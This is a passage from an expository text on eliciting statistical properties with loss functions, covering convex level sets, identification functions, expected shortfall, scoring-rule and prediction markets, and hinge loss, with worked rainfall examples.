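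Both terms are smallest only at x = t, so t is also the only best report for the mixture. The distributions that share one value of an elicitable property, called a level set, must therefore form a convex set. The economist Kent Osband proved this in 1985. Frongillo and Kash derive it from tangents to a convex function. Each report corresponds to a tangent, and the distributions for which that report is best are the points where the tangent touches the function. These points always form a convex set.

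The variance fails this test, so no loss makes it the unique best report for every distribution. A distribution certain to give 0 and one certain to give 1 both have variance 0, but their equal mixture has variance 1/4. The same pair rules out the interquartile range, which is 0 for each distribution but 1 for the mixture.

Whether a number can be elicited also depends on which beliefs are possible. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 whether p is 0.2 or 0.8. If everyone agrees that p is at most one half, each variance corresponds to only one probability. The variance is then elicitable, because a payer can convert the reported variance to a probability and apply the Brier rule.

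Convex level sets also matter for checking forecasts after the event. Calibration, a common check, groups cases that received the same forecast and compares that forecast with their outcomes. Suppose half the cases are certain to be 0, half are certain to be 1, and a model correctly reports a variance of 0 for each. The pooled outcomes have a variance of 1/4, so the model fails the check even though every forecast is correct. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) is about a demanding form of calibration that applies this check within many overlapping groups. It covers elicitable properties and excludes the variance of a yes-or-no outcome because the level sets of that variance are not convex.

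### The mode, and when convexity is enough

The mode, or most likely value, has convex level sets but cannot always be elicited. If two densities both peak at 3 millimetres, so does any mixture of them. With finitely many outcomes, the zero-one loss from the first section elicits the mode. But on a continuous scale, an exact hit has probability zero, so every report has an expected loss of 1.

No other bounded loss works for all densities either. Suppose one did, and consider a density that peaks at 3. If we mix in a narrow spike at 8 that holds a tiny share ε of the probability but is tall enough to be the new peak, the loss must make 8 a better report than 3. As ε shrinks towards zero while the spike stays the tallest point, the expected losses approach those for the original density, so 8 must be at least as good a report as 3 there too. This contradicts strict consistency, which requires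 3 to be the only best report for the original density.

According to Frongillo and Waggoner, Heinrich proved in 2014 that the mode is not elicitable, even for some restricted families of distributions. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler later showed that it is still not elicitable for densities with a single local peak. A scorer can approximate the mode with a loss of 0 for any report within a fixed distance of the outcome and 1 otherwise. This loss elicits the midpoint of the most probable interval whose width is twice that distance, and the midpoint approaches the mode as the interval narrows.

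The spike argument relies on the mode jumping from 3 to 8 after a tiny change in the distribution. A real-valued property with convex level sets can be elicited if it is continuous and no open region of distributions shares a single value. Nicolas Lambert proved this for finitely many outcomes, and Steinwart and colleagues extended it to infinitely many. The last two conditions are not necessary. With finitely many outcomes, the median stays constant over whole regions and then jumps, but the quantile loss still elicits it.

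### Identification functions and Osband's principle

An identification function V(x, y) has an expected value of zero exactly when the report x equals the property. For the mean, V is x − y. For the α-quantile of a continuous distribution, V is 1 − α if x ≥ y and −α otherwise. For the τ-expectile, V is (1 − τ)(x − y) if x ≥ y and τ(x − y) otherwise. In each case, V is essentially the slope of the loss.

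Setting the expected value to zero gives a linear equation in the probabilities. With outcomes of 0, 1 and 10 millimetres, the distributions with mean 3.1 satisfy

−3.1p₀ − 2.1p₁ + 6.9p₂ = 0,

where p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the three outcomes. They form a straight line across the triangle of possible distributions. Level sets of the variance are generally curved, so no such equation describes them.

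Once V is known, it gives all the smooth losses for the property. Suppose a forecaster thinks the outcome is a with probability p and b otherwise, and let x be her best report. Write S′ for the slope of the loss as the report changes. Both expected values must be zero at x:

p·V(x, a) + (1 − p)·V(x, b) = 0

p·S′(x, a) + (1 − p)·S′(x, b) = 0.

So S′(x, a)/V(x, a) equals S′(x, b)/V(x, b). Since this holds for any pair of outcomes, the ratio doesn't depend on the outcome at all, and

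S′(x, y) = h(x)·V(x, y)

for some weight h that depends only on the report. Gneiting names this Osband's principle. Integrating the slope then gives the loss.

For the mean, if h is the second derivative of a convex function φ, integrating gives φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x), the Bregman divergence between the outcome y and the report x. Savage proved in 1971 that, under mild smoothness conditions, no other losses are consistent for the mean. Proper rules for a yes-or-no event are a special case, because the probability of an event is the mean of an outcome that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. For a quantile, the same method replaces the distance x − y in the pinball loss with g(x) − g(y), where g is any increasing function.

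The weight doesn't affect the best report, but it can change which of two wrong reports has the lower expected loss. The econometrician Andrew Patton uses a loss for positive quantities that equals y/x + ln x, apart from a term that depends only on the outcome. Its weight is 1/x², so it also elicits the mean. If the true mean is 3.1, a report of 2 adds 1.21 to the expected squared error and a report of 4.5 adds 1.96. Under Patton's loss, the report of 2 adds 0.112 and the report of 4.5 adds 0.062, so the order reverses.

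### Convex losses for real-valued properties

Patton's loss is awkward for fitting because it is not convex. For a given outcome y, its graph bends downwards once the report exceeds 2y. Squared error is a convex alternative for the mean, but for less familiar properties it may not be obvious that a convex loss exists. Finocchiaro and Frongillo (2018), in *Convex Elicitation of Continuous Properties*, proved that when there are finitely many outcomes, essentially every elicitable, continuous, real-valued property has one. In the earlier sections, a builder could make a composite loss convex by choosing the link. Here the report must be the property itself, so convexity comes from the choice of weight instead.

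The theorem requires the property to be continuous and not constant on any open region of distributions. The property must also have a bounded identification function V, whose expected value is positive when the report is too high and negative when it is too low. For each outcome, V must be continuous in the report and have a continuous, finite slope except at finitely many points, and it must increase near any report where it equals zero.

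A loss is convex when its slope never falls, so the task is to find one positive weight λ(x) that makes λ(x)·V(x, y) rise with x for every outcome y. Consider two outcomes, a and b, and a report x between the values the property takes when each is certain. Let f = V(x, a) be positive and g = V(x, b) negative. Finocchiaro and Frongillo choose

λ = 1/√(−f·g).

The weighted functions are then λf = √(−f/g) and λg = −√(−g/f), and both rise if g/f rises. To check that g/f rises, suppose outcome b has probability c and outcome a has probability 1 − c. At the best report, (1 − c)f + cg = 0, so g/f = 1 − 1/c. Moving the report towards b's value corresponds to a larger c, so g/f rises.

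For a yes-or-no event, f = x and g = x − 1, which gives a loss of

arcsin √x − √(x(1 − x)) if the event does not happen, and

arcsin √(1 − x) − √(x(1 − x)) if it does.

Starting from a different smooth proper rule gives the same loss, because the original weight cancels.

With more outcomes, a single weight λ has to work for all of them. The slope of ln λ must be greater than −V′/V for every outcome with positive V and less than −V′/V for every outcome with negative V, where V′ is the slope of V in x. Because the ratios rise, there is always room between these bounds. For example, Finocchiaro and Frongillo consider a property of three outcomes with the identification functions x − 1, 1/2 + x − x² and x. The second function falls from 0.75 at x = 0.5 to 0.5 at x = 1, so integrating it directly gives a non-convex loss. Multiplying all three functions by e^(2x² − x) before integrating makes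 the loss convex without changing the property. The second function then rises from 0.75 to 1.36 between the same two points.

For a sufficiently smooth property of distributions over finitely many outcomes, four conditions are equivalent: it has convex level sets, it has an identification function, some loss elicits it, and some convex loss elicits it. Finocchiaro and Frongillo leave the case of infinitely many outcomes as an open problem. Their construction would not apply directly to the median on a continuous scale, because its identification function V jumps as the report passes the outcome, although absolute error is a convex loss that elicits the median. Their theorem also covers only single numbers. If a report lists several numbers that are each elicitable, the sum of their convex losses elicits the list, but some lists can be elicited only as a whole.

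### Using two reports when one is not enough

A forecaster can report the variance indirectly by giving the mean of y and the mean of y². For the rainfall belief these are 3.1 and 30.1, so the variance is 30.1 − 3.1² = 20.49. Adding the squared errors of the two reports gives a loss that elicits both means. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) notes that, for any list of averages, a loss of this form is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at no less than some fixed rate.

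A property's elicitation complexity is the smallest number of reports from which a reader can compute it. Researchers usually restrict the reports to some well-behaved class, such as those with identification functions. The variance has complexity 2 in general, but *Unifying Lower Bounds on Prediction Dimension of Consistent Convex Surrogates* (2021) points out that proving a property non-elicitable does not prove that it needs two reports. For example, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is not elicitable over all probabilities, but a reader can compute it from the single report p. The mode of a continuous distribution has infinite complexity.

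Banks and their regulators face this problem with expected shortfall, also known as conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases. If the rainfall numbers were a bank's possible losses in millions, the worst 35% of cases would consist of the 30% chance of losing 10 and another 5% chance of losing 1, so the expected shortfall would be (3 + 0.05)/0.35 = 8.71. The corresponding 0.65 quantile, which bankers call the value at risk, would be 1.

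Expected shortfall does not have convex level sets. For example, the average loss over the worst half of cases is 1 if a loss of 1 is certain, and also 1 if the loss is 2 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. But an equal mixture of these two distributions has an expected shortfall of 1.25.

Fissler and Ziegel proved in 2016 that expected shortfall is elicitable together with its quantile. One loss that works when the shortfall is positive starts from

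z = x + max(y − x, 0)/0.35,

where x is the reported quantile and y the bank's actual loss. If s is the reported shortfall, the forecaster's loss is ln s + z/s. For any positive s, she does best by making the average of z as small as possible, which means reporting the 0.65-quantile for x. The smallest average of z turns out to be the expected shortfall, and the best s equals that average. Reporting the wrong quantile would raise the average of z and therefore distort s. Frongillo and Waggoner explain that regulators can use such losses to test a bank's risk estimates against its later results.

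Another approach is to use more outcomes instead of more reports. If y₁ and y₂ are independent draws from the same distribution, the average of (y₁ − y₂)²/2 is the variance, so scoring one report against this quantity with squared error elicits the variance. Two observations are also enough to elicit the chance that two draws coincide, which is 0.46 for the rainfall belief, even though its complexity with one observation is large. This approach is useful only when outcomes repeat under the same conditions, so it can't be used for a single election.

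### Recovering a distribution from several point values

Reporting the 0.25-, 0.5- and 0.75-quantiles gives three points on the cumulative distribution. In *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, Eyting and Schmidt (2020) tested whether people find this easier than stating probabilities. A participant starts each prediction with an endowment and loses *a* units for each unit of underestimation or *b* units for each unit of overestimation, so her best prediction is the quantile at level *a*/(*a* + *b*). Neither the question nor her answer has to mention quantiles or probabilities. Setting *b* = 3*a* elicits the 0.25-quantile, *a* = *b* elicits the median, and *a* = 3*b* elicits the 0.75-quantile.

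The experimenters pay participants by lottery. They add up the scores for the three predictions and award a fixed prize if the total exceeds a random number. A higher score raises the chance of winning but not the size of the prize, which in theory removes the effect of risk aversion. If the experimenters paid the score directly in money, risk-averse participants would spread their predictions too widely. Experimental results are mixed on whether lottery payments make people behave as if they were risk-neutral.

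The endowment can also distort the reports. A prediction's score can't fall below zero, so once an error is large enough to bring the score to zero, a larger error adds no penalty. A small endowment therefore leads participants to ignore unlikely extremes. Eyting and Schmidt used numerical simulations to arrive at their recommendation of an endowment at least as large as the distance between the participant's 0.25- and 0.75-quantiles, with the penalty rates scaled to one.

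Three quantiles still leave much of the distribution undetermined. For the rainfall belief they are 0, 0 and 10. If a reader also knows that rainfall can't exceed 10 millimetres, the mean must lie between 2.5 and 5, but the quantiles don't reveal the 10% chance of exactly 1 millimetre. The alternative is to fix intervals in advance and ask for the probability of each, which also reveals points on the cumulative distribution. The positions of the points depend on the forecaster's belief when she is asked for quantiles, whereas nearly all of her probability might fall inside a single fixed interval.

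The main experiment had 282 participants at a laboratory in Frankfurt. Half made three point predictions, and half gave probabilities for four intervals, with payments based on the Brier rule. They forecast the sum of ten dice, the number of dots on a screen, a random number from 0 to 99, the number on a ball from an urn, and a past temperature in Frankfurt. They then received a weak or a strong piece of extra information and answered again. Finally, they decided whether to pay a given price for a reward equal to the unknown quantity.

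Point predictions were less accurate than interval probabilities for the dots, where the fixed intervals may have helped people by hinting at the plausible range. For the other tasks, point predictions were at least as accurate after the extra information. For the 0.75-quantile, strong information improved the accuracy of point predictions more than that of interval probabilities. The evidence for the same effect on the median was weaker. After strong information, point predictions also agreed with the later purchase decisions 5% to 20% more often.

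Participants who made point predictions finished their first set of answers 25% faster and reported feeling less insecure. But they answered three questions instead of four, which may explain some of the time saved.

Another 45 participants estimated 225 dots using intervals that the experimenters varied. Shifting the intervals up by 50 dots raised the average of the elicited distributions by about 40. Halving the width of the intervals reduced the standard deviation by about 11, from a baseline of 14. Some of this may be an artefact, because Eyting and Schmidt placed each interval's probability at its midpoint when they calculated these figures. Still, a 40-dot shift in the average with no change in the true number is a good reason to distrust fixed intervals when little is known about what people believe.

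A builder can fit a forecasting program in the same way, with one output for each quantile loss. This avoids anchoring, but separately fitted outputs can be inconsistent. If the program gives a 0.25-quantile of 4 millimetres and a median of 3, no distribution matches both, so the builder has to sort the outputs or constrain their order during fitting.

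## Markets whose participants submit point values, hypotheses or bets

An organiser can use a loss that elicits a mean or a median from one forecaster to run a market among many. Each participant may replace the current report, and the organiser pays her the amount by which she reduces the loss. If L(r, y) is the loss from report r when the outcome is y, a participant who changes r to r′ receives

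L(r, y) − L(r′, y),

which is negative if she made the report worse. Hanson's market scoring rule works this way for distributions. In 2008 Nicolas Lambert and colleagues extended it to any elicitable property, and the general version is now known as a scoring-rule market. Here too, each participant does best by entering her own value of the property.

### A market for a mean

Suppose an organiser wants to know the expected rainfall in millimetres. She opens the market with a report of 2 and pays each trader, in dollars, the amount by which their change to the report reduces its squared error. The first trader expects 5 millimetres and changes the report to 5, gaining (2 − y)² − (5 − y)² = 6y − 21, where y is the actual rainfall. The second trader expects 4 and changes the report to 4, gaining (5 − y)² − (4 − y)² = 9 − 2y.

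| Rainfall | First trader | Second trader | Organiser pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | −$21 | $9 | −$12 |
| 3 mm | −$3 | $3 | $0 |
| 6 mm | $15 | −$3 | $12 |

The first trader expects to gain $9 and the second $1, each according to their own beliefs. As in Hanson's market, the organiser's total payment depends only on the opening and final reports.

Both gains are linear in y because the y² terms in the squared errors cancel. The first trader in effect paid $21 for six shares that each pay a dollar per millimetre, and the second sold two such shares for $9. The organiser could therefore run the same market with shares and a cost function.

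Shares let a trader leave the market before the outcome is known. Suppose the first trader loses confidence while the report stands at 4. She can move it to 1, which amounts to selling her six shares for $15. Her two trades together lose $6 whatever the rainfall, whereas she could have lost $21 if she had kept the shares.

### Betting on a hypothesis

In 2006 Netflix offered $1,000,000 to the first team to improve the company's predictions of film ratings by 10%. A 9.9% improvement would not have won the prize, a 20% improvement would have won no more than a 10% one, and every team had a reason to keep its methods secret. Abernethy and Frongillo (2011), in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, proposed paying for each improvement instead.

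In a crowdsourced learning mechanism, participants can report any hypothesis, such as the parameters of a model. The organiser posts the current hypothesis, and a participant pays a deposit to replace it with another. When trading ends, the organiser reveals test data and pays each participant her deposit plus the amount by which she reduced the loss on those data. The deposit must cover the most she could lose, so that nobody ends up in debt to the organiser. A participant only has to expect that her hypothesis will do better than the current one, without stating a probability or explaining how she found the hypothesis.

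One of the paper's examples is linear regression with squared error. Suppose the hypothesis is a single weight w, which predicts y as w times a measurement x, and the loss is $500 times the mean squared error. The organiser starts at w = 0. One participant changes w to 0.4 and another changes it to 1. The test data then turn out to be two cases, x = 1 with y = 0.6 and x = 0.5 with y = 0.3. The loss is $112.50 at w = 0, $12.50 at 0.4 and $50 at 1, so the first participant gains $100 and the second loses $37.50. The organiser pays a net $62.50, which is the difference between the loss at the opening weight and the loss at the final one. By the paper's formula, the participants would deposit $800 and $1,200. If every x and y lies between −1 and 1, the organiser can never lose more than $500.

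Participants can also bet directly on the predictions, as in a Netflix-style contest where the hypothesis is a list of ratings. The organiser can settle bets on a random part of the list at regular intervals, which gives participants some of the feedback they would get from a leaderboard. A firm with unlabelled data could label a small hidden sample by hand, pay out only on that sample, and still receive predictions for the whole set.

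In the Huffman-code example, a firm pays $1 per bit to store a stream of characters. If the firm assigns probability q to a character, a Huffman code gives it a codeword of about log₂(1/q) bits, so the storage cost is the logarithmic loss. The firm posts its current distribution, and outsiders who know more about the stream can bet on changes to that distribution. One character drawn at random from the stream settles all the bets, so participants have to think about the frequencies in the whole stream.

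The firm can scale the payments by a factor α. Suppose there are four characters with true frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the firm starts by assigning them equal probabilities. The table gives its expected cost per character, including what it pays participants or collects from them.

| Final distribution | Storage | Total with α = 1 | Total with α = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
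| True frequencies | $1.75 | $2.00 | $1.88 |
| (1/8, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2) | $2.63 | $2.00 | $2.31 |

With α = 1, the firm is fully insured against bad advice, because participants who make the code worse pay for the extra storage, but the firm gains nothing from good advice. Abernethy and Frongillo therefore recommend a value between 0 and 1 for a firm that expects the crowd to help.

### Which losses allow shares

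In some of these markets a participant can sell her bet back, and in others she can't. Abernethy and Frongillo show that what matters is whether the loss has the form

L(w, X) = D(ρ(X), ψ(w)) + f(X),

where D is a Bregman divergence, ρ turns the test data X into a list of numbers, ψ turns the hypothesis w into a list of the same length, and f doesn't depend on the hypothesis. The best hypothesis is then the one for which ψ(w) equals the expected value of ρ(X). Any loss that a share-based market implements has this form. Conversely, a loss of this form allows a share-based market if ψ gives different hypotheses different lists and a few conditions on their range hold. The shares pay the entries of ρ(X), and the cost function is the convex conjugate of the function that generates D.

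The logarithmic loss in the Huffman example qualifies, with ρ(X) equal to 1 for the character drawn and 0 for the others. Squared error on a list of predicted ratings also qualifies if the predictions can be any real numbers, because it is already a Bregman divergence.

Squared error in the regression does not qualify. A participant who moves the weight from w to w′ gains

500·[(w² − w′²)·A − 2(w − w′)·B],

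where A is the average of x² in the test data and B is the average of xy. Moving from 0 to 0.4 gives her 400B − 80A. If the weight later stands at 1, she can cancel the 400B only by moving it down to 0.6, but that trade also gives her 320A. She is left with 240A, an amount she won't know until the organiser reveals the data. The loss involves two unknown quantities, and a single weight can't adjust her holdings of each separately.

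### Trade neutralisation

In *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets*, Frongillo and Waggoner (2017) ask which of these mechanisms behave like ordinary markets. They start with two axioms. Incentive compatibility requires that a trader maximize her expected gain by reporting her true value of the property. Path independence, the second axiom, is familiar from cost-function markets. Only scoring-rule markets satisfy both axioms. The axioms also rule out arbitrage, because a report that always had a higher loss than another would never be any trader's best report.

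Their main axiom, trade neutralisation, requires that a trader be able to exit her position with one trade, whatever the current report is. That trade must leave her with a fixed sum larger than the worst result she could have had by holding on. The first rainfall trader did this by accepting a loss of $6 instead of risking a loss of $21. A weaker axiom requires only that some trade improve her worst result.

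A market for the median fails even the weaker axiom. Suppose a trader moves the report from 2 to 5 millimetres under absolute error, so she loses $3 if the rainfall is 2 millimetres or less. Others then move the report down to 1. Raising it would increase her loss if the rainfall is 1 or less, and lowering it would increase her loss if the rainfall is between 1 and 2, so no trade reduces her worst loss of $3. Frongillo and Waggoner prove that the same can happen in any market for any quantile, whichever loss function the organiser chooses.

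The mode fails too. Suppose a market uses the zero-one loss, and a trader changes the most likely outcome from rain to cloud. She gains $1 if it is cloudy and loses $1 if it rains. Someone else then changes the outcome to sun. She can cancel her possible loss from rain by changing it back to rain, but then she loses $1 if it is sunny.

Frongillo and Waggoner also consider whether the organiser's loss can be bounded and whether traders with tiny budgets can take part.

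| Property | Bounded loss | Small budgets | Trade neutralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, finitely many outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quantile of a continuous distribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mode, finitely many outcomes | Yes | No | No |

Each "yes" means that some market for the property satisfies the axiom, although a particular loss may not. For example, absolute error has no upper limit if the outcome can be any real number. The organiser can cap it by passing the report and the outcome through an increasing function with values between 0 and 1, which leaves the median as the best report. Traders with small budgets can take part in a market for a quantile, because moving the report slightly risks only a small amount. In a market for the mode, every change of the report risks the full dollar. If the organiser lowers the stakes so that poorer traders can take part, the report may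 flip back and forth at little cost to anyone, without combining what the traders know.

### Why neutralisation leads back to expectations

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and write each report as the list of its losses under all of them. Adding the same amount to every entry is only a transfer of cash, so ignore such differences. A trader who moved the market from r₁ to r₁′ and now finds it at r₂ needs a report whose list is

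list(r₂) + list(r₁) − list(r₁′).

Trade neutralisation requires such a report for every choice of r₁, r₁′ and r₂. From any position, a trader can therefore reverse any earlier trade or combine any two trades into one. Trading in quantities of shares allows this, and Frongillo and Waggoner prove that every market satisfying the axiom sells a fixed set of securities at prices given by a convex cost function. A trader's expected gain then depends on her belief only through the expected payoffs of the securities, so the market can elicit only what those expectations determine.

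The market may still sell only whole tickets. A trade then reveals a range for an expectation rather than its exact value, as in the earlier logarithmic market. The theorem also implies that a trader could sell an entire collection of earlier bets in one trade, which initially seems a much stronger requirement.

Prices must also stay strictly between the lowest and highest payoffs, at least for the quantities on sale. The quadratic rainfall market breaks this rule. If the report had fallen to 1 millimetre, selling her six shares would have moved it to −2 and left the first trader with a certain loss of $24, more than the $21 loss she was trying to avoid. A market for a quantity that can't be negative therefore needs a different convex function.

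Some tradable contracts for point values do not give a scoring-rule market. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz suggested a contract for the median that pays $1 if the outcome is above the current report and costs the holder $1 otherwise. Suppose the outcome is rainfall in millimetres, and a market maker raises the report by 1 whenever someone buys the contract and lowers it by 1 whenever someone sells. A trader who buys at 3 and sells at 4 gains $2 if the rainfall is between 3 and 4 and breaks even otherwise. Her sale returns the report to 3, so she can repeat the trade as often as she likes. Frongillo and Waggoner point out that the market maker's loss is therefore unbounded, however small the step. With infinitesimal steps, the mechanism becomes the absolute-error market.

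### A market for ratios

One market comes close to neutralisation without eliciting an expectation. Suppose a storm will drop either 8 millimetres of rain in one hour or 12 millimetres in four hours. One security pays a dollar per millimetre of rain, and another pays a dollar per hour the storm lasts. Traders buy the rain security with hour securities instead of cash.

A trader who thinks the two storms equally likely expects 10 millimetres and 2.5 hours. If one rain security costs 3.5 of the hour securities, she expects a small purchase to gain her 10 − 3.5 × 2.5 = $1.25 per rain security. She keeps buying until the price reaches the ratio of her expectations, 10/2.5 = 4. This ratio differs from her expected rainfall per hour, which is the average of 8 and 3, or 5.5.

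Frongillo and Waggoner designed this market and showed that it satisfies the weaker axiom but not trade neutralisation itself. Suppose the trader buys one rain security at 3.5 and sells it at 3.2. Before selling, she would have gained $4.50 in a short storm and lost $2 in a long one. After the sale, she owes 0.3 hour securities, which costs her $0.30 in a short storm and $1.20 in a long one. Selling has reduced her largest possible loss from $2 to $1.20, but the amount she will pay still depends on the length of the storm.

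The best weight in the one-measurement regression is also a ratio, the expected average of xy divided by the expected average of x², so the participant could cancel one unknown quantity but remained exposed to the other. Expectiles also satisfy the weaker axiom, because the difference between the losses of two reports is linear in the outcome outside the interval between them.

### Learned models as bettors

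The traders so far have been people, but a builder can also set up a market among models. Barbu and Lay (2011), in *An Introduction to Artificial Prediction Markets for Classification*, did this to combine classifiers, which are models that predict which of several classes a case belongs to. Each model has a budget β and a betting function, which gives the share φ(k) of the budget it will bet on each class k, depending on the case and the prices. There is no market maker. Instead, a program looks for prices c(k) that add up to one and satisfy

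sum over all models of β·φ(k) = c(k)·B for every class k,

where B is the total amount bet. At these prices the winning tickets pay out exactly what the models bet, whichever class turns out to be correct. Barbu and Lay prove that the prices are unique under mild conditions, mainly that each model bets something on a class whose price is zero and that the number of tickets it wants falls as the price rises.

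After each training case, the program updates every budget:

new β = β − β·[φ(1) + … + φ(K)] + β·φ(y)/c(y),

where K is the number of classes and y is the correct one. The middle term is what the model spent, and the last is what its winning tickets pay.

Suppose two models start with $1 each, and one gives rain a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.4. Each bets half its budget, split between rain and no rain in proportion to its probabilities, whatever the price. The price of a rain ticket is 0.6. If it rains, the first model's budget rises to $1.17 and the second's falls to $0.83, so the price would be 0.63 if they made the same predictions again. If both bet their whole budgets, they would have $1.33 and $0.67 after a rainy day, in proportion to the weights that Bayes' rule would give two models that were equally plausible beforehand.

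A betting function need not contain a probability. One choice takes a raw measurement from each model and sets the price to the logistic function of the measurements' budget-weighted sum. Another lets a model bet only on the cases it covers. Barbu and Lay, for example, treat each leaf of a decision tree, a simple rule that covers only some cases, as a separate bettor that bets only on those cases. They prove that, for models whose bets don't depend on the price, a variant of the budget update performs gradient descent on the average logarithmic loss. The budgets are therefore fitted by a proper scoring rule, even though the models may not output probabilities.

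A test of the market on 31 public data sets used the leaves of 50 random trees as bettors. Leaves with equal, fixed budgets and bets that don't depend on price reproduce a random forest, a standard method that averages many trees. Training the budgets gave significantly fewer errors than the random forest in that test on 22 of the 31 data sets and significantly more on none. Many gains were small. The error rate fell from 16.6% to 14.1% on sonar signals, but only from 10.1% to 10.0% on satellite images. Since the forest is a market with untrained budgets, the comparison mainly shows the value of training them.

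They also used the method to find lymph nodes in 54 CT scans. At three false alarms per scan, it detected 81.2% of the 569 nodes, compared with 79.6% for AdaBoost, an established way of combining simple classifiers. The difference is about nine nodes. These are early results and don't show how such markets would perform with current models.

### Agents with beliefs and utilities

A betting function can describe behaviour that no sensible investor would choose. *Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, 2011) instead gives each agent a probability distribution and a utility function for wealth. Each agent buys whatever maximizes its expected utility, and the market price is the one at which purchases and sales balance.

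Suppose three agents give rain probabilities of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.4. The table shows the price of a rain ticket when each agent has $1, and when the first has $4 and the others still have $1.

| Utility of wealth | Equal wealth | First agent has $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with no debt allowed | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Logarithmic | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Exponential | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With logarithmic utility, the price is the average belief weighted by wealth. With exponential utility, it is the geometric mean of the beliefs, rescaled so that the prices add up to one, and wealth has no effect. With linear utility, the price is the wealth-weighted median only in special cases, such as the first column, although Storkey describes it that way. In the second column, the weighted median is 0.95. At that price, the two sceptics could buy 40 tickets against rain with their $2, while the optimist could afford only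 about four tickets on rain. The market balances at 0.67, where the price equals the optimist's share of total wealth.

Storkey criticises Barbu and Lay's price-independent bets as unrealistic, because the bettor spends the same amount at any price. But an agent with logarithmic utility can bet this way, since by Storkey's formula its best position is equivalent to spending all its wealth in proportion to its probabilities, whatever the prices. The criticism is stronger against other betting functions, which may not maximize any utility.

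Most of Storkey's agents need a full distribution, but some need only an opinion about how the market's prices are wrong. Such an agent might think rain should have twice its present weight relative to cloud and sun, and accept the market's ratio of cloud to sun. If one agent with exponential utility believes all three outcomes are equally likely and another has this opinion, the prices settle at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). With many variables, each agent can correct the few it knows about, and the final prices are proportional to the product of the first agent's distribution and all the corrections.

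### Agents with risk measures

In *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning*, Hu and Storkey (2014) replace utility with a risk measure, which assigns each uncertain payoff a number, higher for riskier payoffs. Adding a guaranteed dollar to a payoff lowers its risk by one, and a payoff that is at least as large as another in every outcome never has higher risk. The measure is convex if the risk of a weighted average of two payoffs is never more than the same weighted average of their risks. Agents trade with a market maker one at a time, and each chooses the trade that minimizes its own risk.

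An agent with a convex risk measure doesn't need to commit to a single probability. Its risk is the largest value, over all distributions Q, of the expected loss under Q minus a penalty for Q. If the penalty is zero when the probability of rain under Q is between 0.4 and 0.7, and infinite otherwise, the agent trades like the earlier bettor whose belief was an interval.

An agent with a particular penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from one distribution behaves as if it had that distribution as its belief and exponential utility. For example, two such agents with beliefs in rain of 0.8 and 0.6 and risk aversion of 1 might trade with a logarithmic market maker that has liquidity 1 and opens at 0.5. The first agent moves the price to 0.67, the second lowers it to 0.63, the first raises it to 0.65, and after further trades it settles at 0.645. In log-odds, this is the average of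 the two beliefs and the opening price, so the market maker affects the final price as a third agent with a belief of 0.5 would. If the first agent were twice as risk-averse, the price would settle at 0.61.

Hu and Storkey prove that every trade lowers the sum of all the agents' risks plus the cost function at their combined holdings, even though each agent acts only in its own interest. With convex risk measures and a suitable convex cost function, minimizing this sum is the dual of the familiar fitting problem of finding the distribution with the smallest total of several penalties. A builder can therefore run the market to solve the fitting problem, or use a fitting algorithm to predict where the market will settle.

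### Are betting odds beliefs?

If a trader can take part without a distribution, perhaps her bets are more basic than probabilities. On this view, a belief is the odds at which someone would bet, provided that nobody can combine her offers into a certain profit. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk have rebuilt much of probability theory from betting games in this spirit. A single probability then describes the special case of a bettor who buys and sells at the same price. Most traders have something closer to an order book, which lists how many tickets they would buy or sell at each price.

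A trader's offers also depend on her wealth and attitude to risk. A trader with logarithmic utility and $1,000 will buy ten times as many tickets at any given price as one with the same utility and belief but only $100. Her larger offers don't mean that she has better evidence. An observer can still recover the belief of a trader like this from the price at which she neither buys nor sells, which equals her probability, but only if she has no other stake in the outcome.

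Like the existing holdings described earlier, an outside stake makes a trader with exponential utility behave as if she had a different belief. Suppose a farmer with that utility and a risk aversion of 1 thinks rain has a 50% chance and would lose $1 if it rained. She makes the same offers as someone with no crops who thinks rain has a 73% chance, so nobody could tell them apart even from the complete order book.

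A defender of the betting view can fairly say that the farmer's odds correctly describe how she will act, which is all a counterparty needs to trade with her. But the odds overstate her own probability of rain by 23 percentage points, which misleads anyone using them to judge whether it will rain, and only information about her crops would reveal the error.

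## Raw scores that record only a decision, and how outcomes restore the probability

A trader who can only buy one ticket or stay out of the market reveals only whether her belief lies above or below the price. Some forecasting models give no more information than that. A support vector machine sorts cases into two classes by finding a boundary between them, and gives each case a raw score that is positive on one side and negative on the other. Builders fit these scores with hinge loss, which depends on getting the decision right and leaves out most of the information about probability.

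### What hinge loss throws away

If the raw score for rain is x, hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − x) if it rains, and max(0, 1 + x) if it does not.

For a believed probability of rain p and a score x between −1 and 1, the expected loss is 1 + (1 − 2p)x. If p is above 0.5, this loss falls as x rises to 1. Raising x further increases the loss on a dry day without reducing the loss on a rainy day, which is already zero. The best score is therefore +1 for every p between 0.5 and 1 and, by symmetry, −1 for every p between 0 and 0.5.

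| Raw score | Expected hinge loss (belief 0.51) | Expected hinge loss (belief 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.02 | 1.98 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 0.03 |

Lindley's transform gives the same answer. It assigns a probability of 1/2 to every score between −1 and 1, and a probability of 1 to every score above 1. Hinge loss has a corner at 1, so a score of exactly 1 gives only a range of probabilities, from 1/2 to 1.

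### Surrogate losses and consistency

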